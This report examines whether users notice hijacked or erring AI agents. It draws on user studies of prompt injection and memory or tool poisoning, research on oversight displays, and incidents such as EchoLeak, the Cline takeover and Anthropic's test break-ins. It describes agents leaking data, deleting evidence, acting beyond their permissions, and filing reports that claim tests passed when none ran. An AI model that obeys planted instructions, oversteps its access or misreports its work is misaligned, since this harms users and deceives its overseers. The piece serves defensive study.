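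An attacker had compromised the agent in every task. In five tasks, the agent read planted instructions. In three, the attack corrupted the agent's memory, and in one it altered the description of a tool the agent used. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose it partly because their attacks on it had succeeded 98.9% of the time in tests before the study, so nearly every participant would face a successful attack.

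The questionnaire for each task asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed "unusual or questionable". Participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked counted as identifying it. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it. Before the tasks, 75.3% of all participants had said they felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

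The contrast arises partly because the confidence question was about errors and unexpected behavior and didn't mention attackers. Identifying an attack was also a demanding standard. One attack used instructions hidden in white text on a web page, so participants could see the strange word it produced but had no way of knowing where it came from. Someone who spots the word can correct it without knowing the cause, so the 8.6% figure is a better measure of whether users can protect themselves. Even so, confidence didn't predict better performance. The more confident participants perceived 8.0% of attacks, and the less confident 8.9%.

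These percentages are probably shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of people. The overall rate was 14.1%, which would be 43 people, but the paper elsewhere counts 85 people who perceived an attack. Both numbers can be correct if 14.1% is a share of tasks, because each person did three. In that case, about 28% of participants perceived an attack at least once.

Some participants may have been alert to attacks for part of the study. The sample questionnaire for one task includes a question about whether anything seemed unusual, followed by an explanation that hidden content had manipulated the output. Anyone who read this before the next task knew what to expect, so unsuspecting users might notice even less. But participants risked nothing of their own, and people may check messages about their own bank account more carefully.

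Participants who saw only the disclaimer missed about nine in ten attacks, which makes the earlier example of a user who notices only 5% of compromises look less extreme.

### What an attentive user could have seen

The nine attacks differed in how much they left for the user to find.

| Task | What the compromised agent did | What could have given it away |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | The word itself |
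| Book a health appointment and a flight | Told the airline about the user's heart surgery | The "special requirements" field of the booking |
| Rank job candidates | Credited one candidate with false strengths | The candidate's résumé |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score | Adding up the answers again |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged it because of a planted comment | The code and its comments |
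| Answer a question with sources | Turned off its web search and invented citations | Looking up the citations |
| Recommend a software package | Suggested a malicious package with a familiar-sounding name | Researching the package elsewhere |
| Compare ride prices | Added $10 to one company's price | That company's own price |
| Answer email | Sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the attacker's email and the reply | Nothing left in the mailbox |

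Users could not have detected the attacks on email, ride prices or the software package from the finished work alone, however closely they examined it. A careful user could have become suspicious, but would have needed outside information to confirm the attack. The false depression score and the invented citations looked just as normal, but the user could check them with some effort.

Attacks that left a visible sign mostly succeeded too. When participants saw only the disclaimer, they reported something unusual in 6.3% of the cover-letter tasks, although the odd spelling was on the page. In the email task the figure was 9.3%, even though the agent had deleted the evidence. Some people may have read the attacker's message before it disappeared, and others may have felt a general unease and answered "unsure". Nobody in the study worked with an uncompromised agent, so these figures can't be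 compared with a false-alarm rate, and some of the 8.6% might have answered "unsure" about any agent.

Li and colleagues also report a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks there. However, the sample questionnaire asks for the severity rating just after it reveals the manipulation. The ratings therefore show that people recognize a serious attack once someone describes it to them, but not that participants knew the task was risky while they were doing it.

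### Experts and habits of thought

One of the paper's main claims is that technical professionals notice less than other users, which it calls an "expert's paradox". With only the disclaimer, professionals perceived 6.8% of attacks and others 9.6%. In the task with the malicious package, the figures were 0% and 8.1%. Those last two figures would fit none of 22 professionals and three of 37 other people noticing the attack. If so, all three would be non-professionals about a quarter of the time even if expertise made no difference.

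The results for education support the claim somewhat better. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But an advanced degree isn't the same as technical expertise, so it is safer to conclude that expertise gave little protection.

Li and colleagues explain the failures by six patterns of thinking:

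- People concentrated on the task and had no attention left for security.
- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- They overlooked a risk because the agent was so useful.
- They took security warnings as a sign of a trustworthy system.
- They assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- They became less careful after good experiences.

The evidence for these patterns consists of participants' comments. One IT professional, for example, mentioned security concerns but was impressed by how much manual work agents could save. This comment doesn't show that the agent's usefulness caused the person to miss an attack, and it could equally describe a sensible trade-off of the kind Herley defended. Longer interviews would reveal more of people's reasoning, but people who missed an attack would still be explaining a failure they didn't notice at the time. Researchers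 could test whether usefulness makes people miss attacks by varying how useful the agent is while keeping the attack the same.

The paper also describes an escalation in which users find the agent useful, then check its work only partially, and finally trust it completely. Comments from different people after one 40-minute session can't establish that order, and researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks to do so.

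Participants rated their trust in the agent's work during the study. Those who put little trust in its work on a task perceived 23.2% of attacks, while those who trusted it more perceived 7.0%. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Distrust may have made people look harder, or they may have seen something odd and trusted the agent less as a result.

### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that reassure

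Each participant was given one of three warnings. One group got a disclaimer once, at the start, and only 24% of them said they had noticed it. A second group got a small reminder beside every reply from the agent. A third group got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
|---|---|
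| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% |

Correct identification apparently rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. Both stronger warnings did better than the disclaimer, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, either about 100 people each or 183, 60 and 60, which makes the comparison less certain.

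Even with an alert that pointed to suspicious output, people reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time. The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed something unusual from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only to 15% for the ride prices and the email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check. The results fit that advice, although each figure for the alert is probably based on only about 20 people. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the ride prices and the mailbox contained little for an interrupted user to find.

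An alert like this needs software that can recognize suspicious output, and that software will sometimes be wrong. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond after a month of false alarms.

Some warnings also raised trust in the agent. People who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The alert group rated the experience as very pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that people valued the interruption. But those who had missed an attack gave higher ratings than those who had not (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5), so some of the pleasantness may have come from not knowing that anything was wrong.

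Over 90% of the people who perceived an attack despite the reminder or with the help of the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but they said this at the end of a study that had just shown them why caution was needed. Li and colleagues propose using simulated attacks as training. This may well work, but nobody has checked whether these participants behaved differently later.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

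A website can mislead an agent without planted instructions. Designers use dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes or questions with confusing double negatives, to push visitors into spending more or giving up data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about.

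Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. They avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors for ten of the 16 designs and less often for two. For the other four, everyone avoided it either way.

The average for all the designs rose from 72% to 85%, but the agent accounts for some of the increase. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator on its own, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The averages below give each design equal weight.

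| Designs | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided on its own | 90% | 98% |
| The five where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the 11 designs, supervisors mostly had to leave a competent agent alone. The other five test supervision better, and people did improve in those. Participants almost always looked closely when the agent asked them to confirm something. They also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Ending the task protects users who don't recognize the manipulation, but it is easier to abandon a researcher's task than to give up on booking a flight they need.

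Participants avoided more manipulative designs when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they seemed to notice them less often. After 66% of supervised tasks, participants said they hadn't been aware of a manipulative design, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, the difference could be due to chance, but participants' comments suggest a possible reason: they had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." As in OpenAI's apartment example, a user can't tell that the agent chose badly without looking at the options it rejected.

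Participants also found it hard to watch the agent. The screen showed its plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The participants had no other task and could pause the recording, so users who watch a live agent while doing other work would probably miss more. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the method of supervision affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them, so supervision may protect people mainly by reducing the number they encounter.

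### Whether people recognize their own lapses

Inattention is more dangerous when people don't notice it, because they don't know to go back and check. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, and one called it "a discipline problem". Others realized only later. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The researchers also ran an experiment to look for such lapses directly.

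In one experiment, 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not detect in the remaining two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. The experiment involved no attacker, but a silent defect resembles a silent compromise.

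Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these participants had simply accepted the code. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they ran or requested checks related to the task's specific requirements in only 40. In one task, for example, the agent's program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Task-specific checks exposed the defect in 35 of the 40 cases, but in five of those 35 the participant didn't understand the evidence.

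Participants could partly tell when they had checked less thoroughly than usual, but they were poor at judging whether they had checked enough. Sixteen caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. They also spent nearly twice as long on defects they fixed as on those they missed. Eye movements and heart rate were no better a guide than participants' own judgment, so an agent's maker couldn't easily use them to warn an inattentive user.

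Skill helped here, unlike in Li and colleagues' study. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The two results are compatible, because programming skill helps people find mistakes in code but gives them no special advantage in noticing that an agent has read a poisoned document. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

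The experiment also gives weak evidence about how long caution lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if a single success can undo the effect of a failure, the caution that Li and colleagues' participants promised may not last through many weeks of accurate summaries.

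Participants improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and users of agents rarely get this kind of feedback.

### What each study counted as noticing

The rates in these experiments differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What counted | What participants knew beforehand | Rate |
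|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Saying "yes" or "unsure" about anything unusual | A general disclaimer | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Describing the attack correctly | A general disclaimer | 2.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Not denying awareness of a manipulative design | Nothing about manipulation | 34% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing the defect | That passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code | 39% |

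A participant in the manipulative-design study could avoid harm without noticing anything, and in five cases a programmer produced evidence of a defect without recognizing it. In the 303-person study, a person could count as noticing a problem without knowing what was wrong. The most useful measure for user safety would be whether the user stopped or limited the harm in time. Only the Tang and Dissanayake studies come close to measuring this, and neither involved a hijacked agent.

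None of these rates is a general detection rate for users. The programmers expected to find mistakes, but most people who work with an agent expect a finished job.

### Whether summaries and logs would help

An agent's summary is the easiest record to read, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But because reports routinely omit most actions, users have no reason to be suspicious when a particular action is missing.

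Some of the agents' claims also had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any, and another reported sending changes that it never sent. The researchers read 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action for 63. The share of unsupported claims is probably lower among all claims, since these 99 were the hard cases. A language model that checked the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63, so automated checking may be too lenient.

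When an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to match the plan more closely than the log of its actions. Nobody had attacked these agents. If hijacked agents do the same, their reports would describe the task the user asked for, even if the attacker hadn't told them to hide the attack.

Full logs contain the missing actions, but people find them hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave an agent several tasks and could read its step-by-step record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another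 task, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then designed a better display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant step. In the last study, participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, with the old display and the new one.

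| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came from accepting more right answers. The new display also made participants more confident when they missed an error. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark.

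Shorter evidence can save users time when they check an agent's answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 web-agent tasks and found that only about a quarter of the logged steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the web pages behind an answer and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In a test with 14 people, the tool reduced time and effort on the tasks that participants completed correctly.

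That approach suits unintentional mistakes better than attacks. The tool keeps only what supports the answer, and a theft usually has nothing to do with the answer. In the earlier mail example, the tool would keep the messages behind the summary but probably drop the search for bank statements. A log for catching attacks would need to show first whatever the task didn't require.

Such a log could reveal some of the attacks that were invisible in the finished work. If the software around the agent records every message sent or deleted, and the agent can't alter that record, the theft of information in the email task would leave a trace. A record of the price each ride company returned would expose the extra $10. For the malicious package, the log would show only that the agent followed a developer guide, and the user would see nothing wrong unless they already knew that somebody had tampered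 with the guide.

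## Reported incidents: how they came to light and what goes uncounted

In the experiments, researchers could count missed attacks because they had planted every one. No one has a complete list of real-world attacks. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent and tells others, so which cases get reported depends partly on how noticeable they are. Most of the best-documented cases are mistakes that no attacker caused. Researchers staged others to demonstrate a weakness, and criminals caused a few.

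### Mistakes that somebody saw

Matt Robb, the Toronto man who misunderstood Muse's "always allow" permission, reviews consumer technology and tried the agent as an experiment. He had entered his address as the pickup location on Facebook Marketplace and assumed Muse would check with him before accepting an offer.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, also gives the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, asked whether the keyboard was available, agreed on a price and received the address. Several hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside, and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology saying that the seller "got tied up". Robb hadn't written any of these messages and said he was never notified of the deal or the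 visit. He first messaged Usman himself about a day later.

Usman had thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, so he had no reason to report a faulty agent. The apology gave him an ordinary explanation for the missed meeting. If Robb had overlooked the conversation, neither would have known anything unusual had happened.

A smaller error from the same week would have been easier to miss. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item. A seller who saw only the final price might blame a slow market.

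Tech founder and investor Shane Mac gave Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, access to his bank data. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the bot posted his balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat program. The post went to the executives' channel under Mac's own name. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

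Mac apparently noticed the leak quickly, since his complaint to the bot began "You just posted". The bot offered to delete the message if it was still up, but that wouldn't have stopped anyone who had already read it from knowing what it said. He was at least lucky that the bot had leaked the data into a channel where he would see it. If it had emailed the same breakdown to a stranger, he might never have found out.

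Deletions are hard to overlook too. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete mail from her inbox. She had to switch off her Mac to stop it, and by then she had lost some of her mail. Jeremy Crane, a company founder, also noticed at once when a coding agent made by Cursor deleted his company's data, because he was monitoring it, but he couldn't stop it.

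These four people were also unusually well placed to publicize their experiences. Robb makes content about technology for a living, Mac and Crane run companies, and Yue works on AI safety. A retired teacher whose agent sent her address to a stranger might complain only to her family, and the case would never reach a newspaper.

Robb reacted like a user who hadn't known what he was accepting. He was surprised by what the permission covered, and he largely disconnected Muse afterwards. But he said he would consider using it again, and he has since been testing Grok Bot, the product that exposed Mac's bank balances. His job is trying out gadgets, so his continued interest is not very surprising, and it is weak evidence of how other users would respond to a visible loss.

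Some incidents remain in dispute. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta replied that Muse can do this only if the user turns on both an Apple security setting and a Muse connector. Aten said he had turned on neither. He may have found a fault, or he may have forgotten or misunderstood a setting, as Robb did. A reader can't tell which from the two statements, and most users who had the same experience wouldn't have a column where they could report it.

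### Mistakes that surfaced only in records

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to send the tip, but Anthropic had given it access to the web and told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen pages, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

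The police had the submission all along, listed as spam in the website's tip records, and found it once they knew what to look for. Sorting it as spam, whether a filter or a person did so, prevented any harm to the investigation but also left nobody with a reason to ask who had sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. The delay is more worrying than the harm, because a serious incident could have looked just as unremarkable in the records.

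Anthropic had a harder time finding several break-ins by its own models. During security tests, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet, and it got into other organizations' real systems.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. It later explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. In August, staff came across the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

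The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The company had complete logs, a security team and a model that could read millions of pages, but it still missed one incident for about seven months and started looking only after a competitor's announcement. Someone using an agent at home may have the log but doesn't have a security team or a model that can search on that scale. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, made a similar point about consumers in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026).

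| Case | Access | What revealed it | Delay before the person or organization affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb | Marketplace profile and pickup address | The aftermath of a stranger's visit | About a day |
| Mac | Bank data and company Slack | A post in a channel he could see | Apparently very short |
| Yue | Mailbox | Messages disappearing as she watched | None |
| Philadelphia police | A public web form | A notice from Anthropic | 81 days |
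| Fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | The internet, by mistake | A search of logs | At least seven months or so |

The people in the first three rows found out within about a day because the mistake appeared somewhere they could see it. The organizations in the last two rows depended on the company that ran the agent. We can't infer from these cases that most mistakes come to light quickly, because a mistake that takes a user seven months to find is unlikely to have become a news story about a product that went on sale in September.

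Banks may notice some agent activity that their customers don't. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that major US banks are detecting unauthorized outside agents in customers' accounts. Some of these agents tried to take actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. Customers may have connected many of the agents themselves, without the bank's agreement. A bank sees a login and an attempted transfer but not what the customer asked for, so it can't easily tell whether an agent was hijacked, overreached, or followed an odd request.

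### Demonstrations and criminal attacks

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025, is the best-known demonstration of an attack that a user wouldn't notice. It worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. The attacker sent the worker an email with instructions written as though for a human reader, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the worker's private documents. It then followed the instructions and put private information into the address of an image. The worker's browser sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

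The worker didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and Copilot didn't need permission to send mail. Aim had reported the weakness to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft fixed it before Aim published. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. That may well be true, since the company could look for traces of the attack in its own systems, but outsiders can't check the claim.

A demonstration like this proves that an attack is possible and often gets the weakness fixed. Lists of AI incidents often include such demonstrations beside real losses, even though the demonstrations have no victims. Whoever builds a demonstration also knows about the attack from the start, as Aim did with EchoLeak, whereas a criminal who found the same weakness would have kept quiet.

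One confirmed attack in 2026 reached real users through a company's agent. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI system to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public project page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that an attacker could take over this system by putting instructions in a report's title, and eventually obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. He published his findings in early February after trying to reach the company. On February 17, somebody used stolen credentials to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

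Cline kept working normally, so a developer who installed the update had little reason to suspect anything. The attacker had added OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but could have added something much worse. The case came to light quickly because the tampered version was public and anyone could compare it with the previous one. An email that hijacks one person's agent is in a private mailbox, where outsiders won't see it.

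The Cline case also doesn't fit the usual categories, because the hijacked agent belonged to the company and the users were harmed by an ordinary bad update. A count of users whose agents obeyed a planted instruction would leave out all 4,000 downloads.

### Counting planted instructions

Victims are hard to count, so some companies count attempted attacks instead. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on links they had seen in 60 days of email traffic. Some links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons carried hidden instructions for the reader's assistant to remember a certain company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 different instructions of this kind, from 31 companies. These were ordinary businesses trying to get recommended, much like the apartment listing in OpenAI's example.

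Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions. It found many kinds, including jokes, attempts to win better placement in AI answers, and a smaller number aimed at stealing data or causing damage. Most of the malicious ones were fairly crude.

Both scans measure attempted attacks, not how many succeeded. A planted instruction does harm only if it reaches an agent that obeys it and has access to something worth taking. As an invented example, suppose a scan counts a million emails containing planted instructions. There would be 20 compromises if agents read 2% of the emails and obeyed 0.1% of those they read, but 5,000 if they read 10% and obeyed 5% of those.

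A scan can also undercount attacks because it finds only the wording it was built to detect, which a skilled attacker avoids. A scan of public pages also misses attacks sent by email. And a single page in Google's count could have misled thousands of agents or none.

### What 20 reports can mean

Suppose that newspapers report 20 incidents in a year, and that everybody who notices an incident reports it. There were then about 400 incidents if users notice 5% of them, or about 40 if they notice 50%. The reports can't show which total is right, because they contain no information about the incidents that nobody noticed.

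Many people who notice a problem don't report it. If users notice one in five incidents, connect half of those with their agent, and tell a journalist about one in ten of the incidents they connect, then 1% of incidents reach the public, and the 20 reports represent about 2,000 incidents.

The reports also give a misleading picture of which incidents are typical. In another invented example, agents make 100 obvious mistakes and attackers carry out 400 quiet thefts:

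| | Incidents | Share that users notice and report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Quiet thefts | 400 | 5% | 20 |

If thefts made up 80% of incidents but only 20% of reports, a reader of the news would conclude that clumsy agents are the main danger and hackers a minor one. The real proportions may be very different, and clumsy agents may indeed be the main danger. But we would expect a public record full of mistakes like Robb's and Mac's in either case.

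Misreporting can also inflate the count. Someone who finds a strange charge on their card may blame the agent when a thief got the number from a shop. Journalists may also cover one striking case so often that it seems like several. Both are good reasons to check individual reports, but checking them won't show how many incidents went unnoticed.

An agent's provider could estimate the share of incidents that users notice by examining a random sample of sessions, finding the compromised ones, and checking how many of those users had already complained. If the audit found 40 compromised sessions and two of the users had noticed, the best estimate of the share would be 5%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. If everyone who notices an incident reports it, the 20 reports would then imply between about 120 and 3,300 incidents. That range is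 wide, but it rules out a total as low as 40.

Such an audit would miss any attack that the auditor didn't recognize. It would also require people or software at the company to read records of users' private mail, which is something users say they fear. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that an audit of this size is feasible, though most of the transcripts came from the company's own tests.

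### What victims of ordinary data breaches know

Research on ordinary data breaches gives some idea of how often victims stay unaware. For *"Now I'm a Bit Angry"* (2021), Mayer and colleagues asked 413 people to look up their email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches. They showed each affected person up to three breaches that had exposed their data. In 74% of cases, the person hadn't known about the breach.

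Somebody had already discovered these breaches and made them public, and in many places the law requires companies to tell the people affected. Participants were still unaware of the breach in about three-quarters of cases, though some had probably received a notice and forgotten it or thrown it away. When an agent leaks one user's mail and nobody notices, the user has no database to check and there is nobody to notify them.

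The 74% can't serve as an estimate for agents, because an agent's user can at least open the log or the Sent folder, whereas a customer can't see a theft from a company's servers. But it is a reason to doubt that people generally find out when somebody takes their data.

Companies often take more than a week to find intruders, even when they have security staff. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the organization found the intruder itself, 26 days when an outsider told it, and five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand. More than half of the organizations first learned of the intrusion from someone else.

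An attacker who hijacks a personal agent may never announce it, and the agent's user is unlikely to hear from an outside investigator after 26 days. Eleven days may be enough for an agent to handle hundreds more tasks with the attacker's instructions still in its memory.

Mandiant's medians have the same gap as the incident reports, because Mandiant can measure the length of an intrusion only if somebody discovered it. If more than half of all intruders were never found, the median intrusion would have no end date, but the published median could still be 11 days.
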